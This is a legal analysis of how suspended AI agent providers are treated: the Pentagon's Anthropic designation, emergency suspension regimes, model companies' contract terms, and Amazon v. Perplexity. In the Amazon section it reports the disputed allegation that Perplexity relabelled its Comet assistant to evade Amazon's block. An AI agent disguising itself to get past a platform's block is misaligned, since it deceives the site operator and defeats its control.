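An earlier case, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), is closer to a suspended agent's situation. A private utility in Pennsylvania cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity for non-payment, and she argued that due process entitled her to notice and a hearing. The Court disagreed, even though the state regulated the utility heavily and had perhaps given it a monopoly. A provider that loses access to a model has a weaker claim than she did, since it can usually find another model company. A private company's obligations to such a provider have to come from contracts, statutes or the company's own promises.

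If an official threatens to investigate a model company unless it closes an account, a court may treat the closure as the government's act. The decision is still the company's if the official only sends it a log of suspicious purchases and urges it to look into them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The NRA sued the regulator rather than the insurers, and a provider in the same position would usually do best to sue the official as well, rather than the company.

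A cruder example came on 27 February 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A contractor that cancelled its Claude subscription the next morning would have been following an order, but the government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the announcement, as Judge Rita Lin noted in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

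### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, adding, "This decision is final."

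Under Secretary Emil Michael then wrote a four-page risk assessment, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and the determination took effect immediately. The company had no chance to answer the assessment beforehand and saw it only after going to court.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that each had to be challenged in a different court. The courts reached opposite results. CCIA is a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

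| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Was notice due before the exclusion? | Yes, because the Pentagon showed no urgency | No, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
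| Did the missing procedures matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic responded later and failed |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term, not for speech |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion remains in force |

Lin applied the *Mathews* factors. Anthropic stood to lose its reputation and, by its own estimate, several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The risk of a mistake was high because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter. Lin also found no urgency, because the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it.

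Lin relied on more than due process. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was then negotiating the disputed contract, provided it instead. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close". Lin also held that nine agencies had broken section 558(b), which forbids sanctions that the law does not authorise. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

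The government had a better case in Washington. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. In April the same court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of military technology during a war.

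Judge Henderson dissented on the definition. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deceptive acts, not open enforcement of a contract. The majority answered that the statute depends on what a supplier does, not why. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible, at least on the definitions.

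They are harder to reconcile on notice. The Pentagon had allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. The designation could still have been urgent, because an army can't replace its software overnight and may want to stop new purchases immediately. But the Pentagon could have given Anthropic a week of that period to answer Michael's memo. A warning would also have revealed little, since Hegseth had directly threatened the company with the designation on 24 February. The government can reply that Anthropic therefore already knew what was coming. Lin's response was that Anthropic knew about the contract dispute but not about the technical accusations, which were the part it could have corrected.

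The ruling that any error was harmless matters more for future cases. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority concluded that an earlier response would have made no difference. Five weeks before that ruling, a different panel of the same court had refused to make that assumption in the Hesai case. The facts differ, because the Pentagon gave Hesai no chance to answer its evidence before relisting the company, while Hegseth received Anthropic's response before confirming his decision. But he had already publicly called the decision final, which makes an official less likely to change his mind. If rejecting a late response is enough to excuse the lack of an earlier one, an agency can excuse almost any failure to give notice in this way.

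A company may stay cut off even if a court agrees that it didn't get proper notice. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back so that the Pentagon could hear it properly, but left the company on the list in the meantime. Lin gave Anthropic more relief because she found the designation wrong in substance as well as in procedure.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. At the start of December, the exclusion under section 4713 was still in force, but the designation under section 3252 was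 not.

Anthropic was a model supplier in a contract dispute, and nobody accused an agent built on Claude of stealing or breaking anything. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might cut off the military's access. The case is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a government needs against a harmful agent. An agency facing a theft in progress would have a much stronger claim to urgency than the Pentagon did, and could probably suspend the provider first under either court's approach. It would still have to hear the provider soon afterwards.

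## How regulators review emergency suspensions quickly

An agent provider suspended by a government agency will want to know who reviews the decision and how soon. Several agencies already suspend first and review later, such as when they ground a pilot, stop a pharmacy from handling opioids or halt trading in a company's shares. Their rules differ on how soon the review must happen, what the reviewer may look at, and whether the suspension continues if the reviewer is late. The last difference may matter most to somebody losing money every day.

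### Grounding a pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that American pilots, mechanics and airlines need in order to work. Normally a holder can answer the FAA's charges before losing a certificate and keep using it during an appeal. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), or section 44709, makes an exception. If the FAA tells the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, that there is an emergency and safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once. The pilot then has to surrender the certificate even if he appeals, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

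The pilot can then ask for an emergency review, which decides only whether he must stay on the ground while the case continues. He has 48 hours to request it, and an NTSB judge has five days to rule. Under the board's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the FAA has two days to reply in writing and there is no hearing. Neither side can appeal the ruling to the board.

Whatever the judge decides, a full hearing follows within 30 days of the appeal. It typically lasts a day or two, and the judge announces the decision at the end. The board can reject the FAA's findings of fact, and it reviews whether a preponderance of the evidence supports the judge's findings. It must finish the whole case within 60 days of the appeal.

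Review can be very quick. *A Support Network Like No Other* (Perkinson, 2025), an article in the magazine of the union that defended an airline pilot, describes his case. He fell off a scooter and flew the next day, before X-rays showed broken ribs and a punctured lung. On 10 March 2025, more than two and a half years later, the FAA revoked his certificates, alleging that he had known he was unfit. He had recovered long before and had flown over 860 hours without incident. On 17 March a judge called the FAA's reasoning "specious" and ordered it to return the certificates. The pilot could have kept flying and waited a year or more for an ordinary hearing, but he wanted to clear his name. His trial began on 1 April, and the judge dismissed the case on the third day.

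### Assuming the accusation is true

In the emergency review, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. A pilot accused of flying drunk can argue that he is no danger now, but not that he was sober. In the break-even formula, this amounts to setting p to one and asking only whether H is large enough.

Congress created the emergency review in 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that 24 people asked for a review in the first six months and none got their certificate back. Six of them lost on procedure, including one who missed the 48-hour deadline and two who forgot to attach a copy of the order. The other 18 losses do not prove much by themselves, since a judge who granted one petition in ten would still have about a 15% chance of refusing 18 in a row. But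 the chief judge, William Fowler, had decided all of them, and when asked what circumstances could ever justify a stay, he replied that it would be "hard to think of any."

One of the 24 was an aircraft dispatcher named Baird. An FAA audit had found gaps in her college's training records, and she promptly sent the agency certified details showing that she had completed the training. She heard nothing for about five months, and then the FAA suspended her. Fowler found the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the suspension, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that her qualifications were unproven. Baird had the evidence that would have cleared her, as agent providers often will, but the emergency review gave her no way to use it.

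The NTSB relaxed the test in 2003. Until then, a judge could intervene only if the FAA had abused its discretion. Since then, the judge has asked whether safety would probably suffer if the holder kept working during the appeal. *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), an NTSB proposal for further changes, describes a successful petition. The FAA had accused a pilot of leaving a drug test early. He submitted proof that he had passed a breath test and, within about three hours, a drug test at his own expense. This did not show that he had stayed for the original test, but it did show that he was no immediate threat, and the judge granted his petition.

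Pilots' groups wanted the board to drop the assumption of truth. A transport union proposed that the FAA have to show a substantial likelihood of winning, as a party asking for a preliminary injunction often must. An air transport association would have accepted a presumption in the FAA's favour if the pilot could rebut it. The board rejected both alternatives in the final version of *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012). It had four judges for the whole country and said they could not arrange a hearing, hear witnesses and write a decision within five days. It also did not want to hold these hearings by telephone, because judges would find it harder to tell whether a witness was honest. It did, however, require judges to consider relevant evidence about whether there was an emergency.

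A similar rule would help some agent providers. If thieves had used the travel agent to charge stolen cards, the provider could show that it had closed their accounts and now checks every card, so a further suspension would prevent little. But if the cardholders had approved the purchases, the provider could not argue this until the full hearing. This is a serious defect for agents, because early in an incident the main doubt is usually whether the accusation is true. The rule is justified on the grounds that the full hearing comes within weeks, so the case for it weakens if that hearing is delayed.

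### Emergencies that took months

The best outcome figures come from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors. It covers 3,742 cases that the FAA began with an emergency order and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, before the emergency review existed.

| Final outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate revoked | 1,691 | 45% |
| Certificate suspended | 1,209 | 32% |
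| FAA dropped the case | 170 | 4.5% |
| FAA's action reversed | 52 | 1.4% |
| Other or unknown | 620 | 17% |

The FAA was therefore clearly wrong, or unable to prove its case, about 6% of the time. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because some of the 620 other cases ended when the holder passed a new examination, and a mechanic who passes may have been competent all along. The 1.4% is a share of all orders, and many holders may never have appealed, so it is not an overturn rate.

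This is a far better record than that of the hypothetical detector whose flags were right 8.7% of the time, but the FAA had much longer to investigate. In half of the cases, it issued the order more than about four months after learning of the violation, and in some, more than two years after. The holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. Judging by these figures, an agency that investigates for months is seldom reversed, but we can't use them to estimate how often a platform acting within a minute would be wrong.

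Such delays make it hard to believe that every case was an emergency. In an early petition, a pilot named Esser pointed out that his latest alleged violation was 17 months old. Fowler answered that "emergency" can also describe a serious situation that is not urgent. *Acting unethically?*, from the aircraft owners and pilots association AOPA, accuses the FAA of using emergency orders to get around a rule against stale complaints. The judge in the scooter case relied partly on a 2024 law that gives the FAA two years to act or close an investigation.

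The FAA has a better argument for emergency action when the danger continues. In February 2026, it revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Texas charter company, for allegedly faking the training records of at least ten pilots between 2019 and 2024 (FAA, 2026). A pilot who never passed his checks is still a danger, even if the FAA was slow to find out. Esser had flown without a valid medical certificate, but he had one again by the time of the order, so grounding him prevented much less. Similarly, a flaw in an agent's booking program is urgent until it is fixed, even if the airline took months to notice it, but one unauthorised purchase last year probably is not.

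Some certificate holders win their cases. The board decided in 2009 that the FAA's case against Air Trek, a charter company, was unsupported, and later awarded the company its legal fees. AIN's *NTSB overturns FAA certificate revocation* (2007) describes another case, in which the board reversed an order against the owner of a Long Island charter firm in less than five weeks. That is quick by court standards, though it may still be too long for a small business.

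### When the reviewer is late

The board cannot extend the pilot's 48-hour deadline. The statute also sets deadlines for the board, but it provides no consequence for missing them.

This mattered on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to fund much of the government. NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) announced that the agency was sending all its judges home without pay and postponing all hearings, including emergency hearings. The judges also could not issue decisions during the shutdown, which lasted 43 days, so a pilot grounded on the first day could not have received even the five-day ruling until it ended. The notice did not suspend the FAA's orders in the meantime. NTSB's *Notice* warned in January 2026 that the same would happen if funding lapsed again.

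The system was already near capacity. In the NTSB's *Standing Order 25-1*, from April 2025, the acting chief judge reported 24 emergency appeals in 40 days. That pace was 150% above normal, which implies about 90 appeals in a normal year. The office was also about to lose more than half of its support staff. He stopped scheduling ordinary hearings until the judges had dealt with the emergencies, so people appealing a refused medical certificate had to wait longer.

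### Controlled drugs

Doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle controlled drugs such as opioids. Section 824(d) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the DEA suspend a registration as soon as it starts revocation proceedings, if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety".

Congress defined that phrase in 2016. The registrant must have failed to keep drugs from reaching the illegal market, or failed in some other duty of registration, and that failure must create "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur unless the DEA acts at once. This is narrower than what the FAA treats as an emergency, and a serious violation that has ended would not qualify.

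John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in 2017 that the definition had made it almost impossible to suspend a drug company. A wholesaler's pills pass through a pharmacy and usually a prescription before they hurt anybody, so it is hard to show that a fault in the warehouse creates an immediate threat. A government trying to suspend a model company under a similar definition would face the same problem, because any harm would come through an agent provider and a user. But the definition also counts drug abuse as a harm, and abuse is much easier to foresee than death when a pharmacy is filling obviously false prescriptions.

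The registrant can ask for an early hearing, which the DEA has to hold as soon as reasonably possible. A DEA judge hears the evidence and recommends a result, but the agency's administrator makes the final decision. Similarly, under the eCFR, the head of the Federal Railroad Administration may preside over the review of that agency's own emergency orders. The DEA has no fixed deadline for its decision, and the suspension continues until the case ends, including any court appeal, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court lifts it.

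The lack of a deadline can also protect a guilty registrant. In May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, over its opioid shipments. A federal court blocked the suspension within days and the DEA withdrew it. The agency's judge recommended revocation in 2019, but the administrator did not order it until May 2023, and the company kept shipping drugs in the meantime. With the same delay, an innocent wholesaler whose suspension stayed in place would have been closed for five years.

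### Ten days without trading

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can halt trading in a company's shares if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It does not have to hear from the company first or meet any stated level of proof. But the halt can last only ten business days.

The SEC once tried to avoid the ten-day limit on trading suspensions. In November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company it suspected of issuing false press releases. It kept trading closed for almost 14 months by issuing a new order whenever the last one was about to run out. Samuel Sloan, who had traded the shares, sued. The SEC argued that it had reconsidered each time whether a suspension was needed. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled without dissent that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension because of a single set of circumstances.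 Congress had separately allowed suspensions of up to a year, but only after notice and a hearing, and repeated ten-day orders would have made that procedure unnecessary.

A limit like this protects people even if no one reviews the case. A company can petition the SEC to end the halt early, but if the SEC ignores the petition, trading may still resume after ten days. In the earlier example, a flag justified suspending an agent for six days, so an order limited to ten days could keep an honest agent offline for at most four days longer than justified.

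The effects of a halt can last much longer. Brokers generally cannot resume quoting shares that trade outside the main exchanges until one of them has reviewed current information about the company, and no broker is required to do that review. A reinstated agent could similarly remain blocked by other websites that copied its name onto their blocklists during the suspension.

### Dangerous products in the European Union

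The European Union treats an AI system much like any other product that might be unsafe. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which can order a company to fix a product or take it off the market. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires them to state their exact grounds and to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

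Article 79 of the AI Act sets out a procedure for AI systems that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can impose provisional measures, such as a ban in its own country.

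It then has to notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. If one does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure should stand. The periods shrink to 30 and 60 days for practices the act forbids outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

The ordinary route is slow for an agent, because ten working days to respond and 15 to make corrections add up to five weeks. An authority could move much faster by using the urgency exception and setting a shorter period for corrections. But a company suspended this way is promised a hearing only "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline, so it knows less about when it will be heard than an American pilot does.

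Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities have less to enforce under it for now because amendments adopted that year postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, though it does not mention them as a separate category. It is harder to identify what a harmful agent would have breached. Travel booking is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the act requires little of a booking agent's provider beyond making clear that the agent is an AI. Thieves who use the agent to charge stolen cards are breaking other laws. If an authority found no breach of the AI Act, it would have nothing to order the provider to correct under Article 79. The remedies are also broad. Withdrawing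 the agent from the market would cut off its 40,000 users, although the airline might have needed to stop only 12 sessions.

### The four systems compared

| | Aviation (FAA) | Controlled drugs (DEA) | Securities (SEC) | AI systems (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency affecting air safety | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Public interest and protection of investors | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach of the AI Act |
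| Standard at the start | FAA's allegations assumed true | Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat | The SEC's opinion | Sufficient reason to evaluate, then a finding of breach |
| Who reviews | A judge at a separate agency | A judge at the DEA, then its administrator | The SEC, if someone petitions | The same authority, then the Commission if anyone objects |
| Deadline | 5 days for the emergency review, 30 for a hearing, 60 for a final decision | No fixed date | Ends after 10 business days | Prompt review after urgent action; 3 months for objections |
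| If the deadline passes | Order stays in force | Suspension continues until the case ends | Trading may resume | Measure stands if nobody has objected |

Companies and pilots can also go to court in all four systems, though usually not within days.

### What would work for agents

All four systems handle far fewer cases than a large platform would. The NTSB handles about 90 emergency appeals in a normal year, and its *Office of Administrative Law Judges* lists three judges and a vacancy. The hypothetical platform with a million agents wrongly flagged 9,990 of them. If it suspended all 9,990 and only one in a hundred appealed, a single round of flags would produce about 100 appeals, more than the NTSB gets in a year. A platform would have to suspend far fewer agents than it flags, or use software to settle most of the appeals.

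Regulators also know whom they are suspending, and a grounded pilot cannot return under another name the way a card thief can. But a thief who can open a new account has little reason to appeal, which may make a platform's appeals easier to manage. If the platform requires people who appeal to identify themselves and hand over their records, most of those who do may be honest.

Independent review is harder for a platform to copy. The NTSB can overrule the FAA because Congress made the NTSB a separate agency. A platform can hire its own reviewers, but they would be more like the DEA's judges, who recommend a decision to the head of the agency that ordered the suspension.

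How quickly a hearing can happen also depends on how much help the respondent has. The scooter pilot's union gave him two lawyers, a doctor and paralegals, converted a conference room into a courtroom, and prepared in 21 days for a case that would normally take a year or more. A two-person company that sells a booking agent would struggle to do the same. If it has only 48 hours to appeal, it may lose by missing the deadline because nobody read the suspension email over the weekend.

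Suspensions of agents should be easier to review than suspensions of pilots in one respect. The NTSB assumes that the FAA's allegations are true mainly because judges need to see witnesses and cannot arrange a hearing in five days. A dispute over forty tickets depends largely on logs, the traveller's instructions and the bank's records, which both sides can send within hours. A reviewer could therefore test the facts in the first few days without a hearing, although somebody would still have to check that the records were genuine.

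The SEC's automatic time limit is the easiest rule to adopt because it needs neither a judge nor a hearing. But a harmful agent also gets its access back if reviewers are too busy to look at the case in time. The SEC can seek a longer suspension through a hearing, and a platform would need a similar way to extend a suspension when it has the evidence.

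## What private companies owe those they cut off

When an agent provider loses access to a model, its rights come mainly from the contract it accepted when it signed up, because the Constitution does not bind the model company. A few statutes, most of them European, add to those rights. The provider cannot turn to anyone like the NTSB judge, who has five days to decide whether a pilot stays grounded.

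### What the contracts promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each suspend a business customer without hearing from it first, but they need different amounts of evidence. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a suspension if the company "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking its policies. One card thief among the travel agent's 40,000 users would be enough. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allows a suspension if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, if the law requires it, or if there is a security emergency. It has no "reasonably believes" clause. When a single user is at fault, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the customer is slow.

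For most policy violations, Google (2025) gives its Cloud customers 24 hours to correct the problem and suspends them only if they don't.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a violation | Reasonable belief | A violation | Google "becomes aware" of a violation |
| Other grounds | Risk to the service, legal bar, a material rise in costs, loss of a supplier | Legal duty, security emergency | Protecting the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal duty |
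| Notice | Reasonable efforts to notify in writing | Reasonable efforts to notify beforehand, unless speed is necessary | 24 hours for a policy violation, none in urgent cases |
| Reasons | No promise | No promise | On request after an immediate suspension |
| Scope | All or part of the service | Reasonable efforts to keep it narrow in a security emergency | All or part of the service |

Google's 24-hour cure period is less secure than it looks. A separate clause lets Google suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of several restrictions, one of which prohibits using the service in violation of the same policy. Read literally, this exception covers every case in which the customer would have had 24 hours. A court might read it more narrowly, since otherwise the cure period would have no purpose, but a provider could not rely on that reading in the first hour of a suspension.

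All three contracts are also written as if the customer has something to fix. Anthropic restores access after the cause of the suspension "is cured, where curable", and OpenAI does so once it has verified that the customer resolved the problem. A customer suspended over a false alarm has nothing to cure. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the circumstances behind it "have been resolved", which could also cover Google discovering its own mistake. As of December 2024, Google also offered an appeal on a support page and said a team member would usually reply within two business days.

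Anthropic can require customers to provide information about how they use its service. That could help an honest customer clear itself, but the contract does not oblige Anthropic to ask for the information before suspending access.

Suppose the provider pays $200,000 a year for its model and a mistaken suspension costs it $100,000 a day for two weeks. Anthropic's terms exclude all liability for a suspension, so the provider would recover none of the $1.4 million. OpenAI's terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, although neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Google's terms also cap its liability. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company exempt itself from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury, but an honest mistake would not count as either.

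Ending the contract takes longer than suspending it. Anthropic normally has to give 30 days' notice before it terminates, and OpenAI has to allow 30 days to cure a material breach. But neither they nor Google set a maximum length for a suspension, so a provider's agent could stay suspended for the whole 30-day notice period. Google has also weakened its cure period: since September, it can terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

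A customer with enough bargaining power can get much better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement approved for US government buyers in April 2026 removes policy violations as a ground for suspending the service and limits any suspension to as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract during a dispute over an alleged breach, whereas a small provider can expect nearly the opposite.

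The small provider's fastest remedy may be a court order like the one Alegeus obtained against DigiCert. Disputes under Anthropic's contract go to an arbitrator after 45 days of informal talks, but either side can ask a court for an injunction. The provider would still have to persuade a judge that Anthropic probably broke the contract. That would be hard if there was a flag, even a mistaken one, because the contract allows suspension on reasonable belief.

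### Good-faith blocking in American law

A provider may have no contract with the airline or security firm that blocks it. It could try suing for interference with its business, but Section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives some protection to companies that block things online. The section covers "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that a service considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that supply others with the tools to block such material.

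In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the second part to security software. Zango gave free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements. Kaspersky's program treated Zango's software as potentially harmful and interfered with it, so Zango sued. The court held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied a filter and considered Zango's software objectionable. A user who disagreed could uninstall Kaspersky's program and buy another.

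Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that companies could abuse the reasoning. A browser company, for example, could hide websites that favoured its competitors and claim that it found them objectionable.

Ten years later, the same court heard a case of this kind, *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sold programs that remove malware. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began labeling Enigma's products "potentially unwanted programs", which made them difficult to install on its users' computers. Enigma said the criteria were an excuse to hurt a rival, while Malwarebytes said it was applying them honestly. The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons.

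The rivalry mattered because Congress wanted the law to encourage companies to develop filters and compete for the users who wanted them, and a company that uses its filter to disable another filter works against that aim. The rivalry also weakened the argument for deferring to a security firm's expertise. Users normally trust such a firm to decide what is dangerous, but they have less reason to when it profits from the decision. The dissenting judge objected that the statute contains no exception for competitors, and Justice Thomas made a similar criticism when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

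The ruling only let Enigma try to prove its claims; it did not establish that Malwarebytes had acted in bad faith. This is modest protection for a wrongly blocked agent, but it is useful because evidence of a company's motives is usually in its own emails, which a plaintiff cannot see until the case gets past the first stage. However, a large platform that sells its own shopping agent competes with nearly every agent it might block, including the fraudulent ones, so a fraudster could also allege that rivalry motivated the block and make the platform pay to defend a lawsuit.

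It is uncertain how much of this, if any, applies to agents. A security firm's filter that blocks an agent across thousands of sites resembles Kaspersky's program. The statute fits an airline that declines an agent's booking less well, because a request to buy a ticket is not obviously "material" that the airline is keeping from anyone. Even if the airline had no immunity, the agent's provider would need a legal claim, and American law gives businesses no general right to use an airline's website.

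### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon tried to use an anti-hacking law to keep an AI agent out of its store. According to the opinion by Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release of the Comet browser that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity released Comet in 2025 without a label that would have let Amazon detect when a user had switched on the AI assistant and block it. Amazon, which had launched its own agents that year, sued in November.

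The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A private company can sue if it suffers at least $5,000 in losses in a year. Toward that threshold, Amazon counted the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by entering Amazon accounts with its users' permission but without Amazon's. She had called it a close question at the hearing. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for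 continuing to send messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal.

On 4 August a panel of three judges unanimously vacated it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new. The answer depended on which computer contacts which. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks its assistant to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

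Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon answered that Safari does not decide what to click. Smith acknowledged that the assistant does more than an ordinary browser, but he treated it as a tool. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so he concluded that the user had accessed Amazon. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court there assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission.

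Another reason the panel read the CFAA narrowly was that it is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access broke the law, a customer who asked its assistant to buy soap might be guilty of helping it do so. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also thin. It argued that the assistant "may not select the best price" or the best delivery method, which might damage customers' opinion of Amazon. The panel found this too remote, partly because the customers had chosen the assistant themselves. Amazon also pointed to security risks that researchers had reported in Comet, but only one involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. The panel wanted evidence connecting the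 danger to Amazon's store, though it did not require proof that anyone had already lost money.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor" and read the appeal decision as agreeing with that view. This is a bit harsh on Chesney, since *Power Ventures* was the closest precedent and the panel found no perfect match among the earlier cases. In September the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, so the decision remained law in nine western states.

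### What Amazon can still do

The decision limits one kind of lawsuit and does not oblige Amazon to let any agent in. Smith wrote that Amazon can still control access through the terms of service its customers accept. He did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort law. Amazon can also still block any visitor its software recognises as an agent, as it did with Muse that same September.

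The legal consequences are less clear when an agent evades such a block. Amazon says that after it first identified and blocked Comet's assistant, Perplexity knowingly changed the browser's label to get around the block. Perplexity disputes this, and the panel did not resolve it. The panel also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would count as entering Amazon's servers. Disguising the assistant after a block would be an obvious point of dispute.

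The ruling may protect fewer agents than the headlines suggested. The travel-booking agent in the earlier example runs on a server that its provider rents, and that server contacts the airline directly, so the provider lacks the fact that helped Perplexity most. If the airline sent the provider a letter telling it to stay away, *Power Ventures* would be a more worrying precedent for the provider than it was for Perplexity. Two agents that do the same thing for the same traveller could have different legal positions because one runs on her laptop and the other on a rented server.

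The decision also changes whom a platform is likely to punish. Amazon has a contract with the shopper but may have none with the agent's provider. If it cannot easily sue the provider, its strongest remaining remedy is to enforce its terms against the shopper, at worst by closing her account. She would lose her order history and her returns over software she may have believed was allowed. Blocking the agent's purchases but leaving her account open would harm her much less.

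### European rules on reasons and complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some of the procedural rights that American contracts leave out. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A host that removes a user's content or suspends her account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must give her a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement must include the facts, the rule she broke, whether software made the decision and how she can challenge it. The host can still act immediately if it sends the statement at the same time. It owes no statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, commercial and high-volume, which would exclude much ordinary spam.

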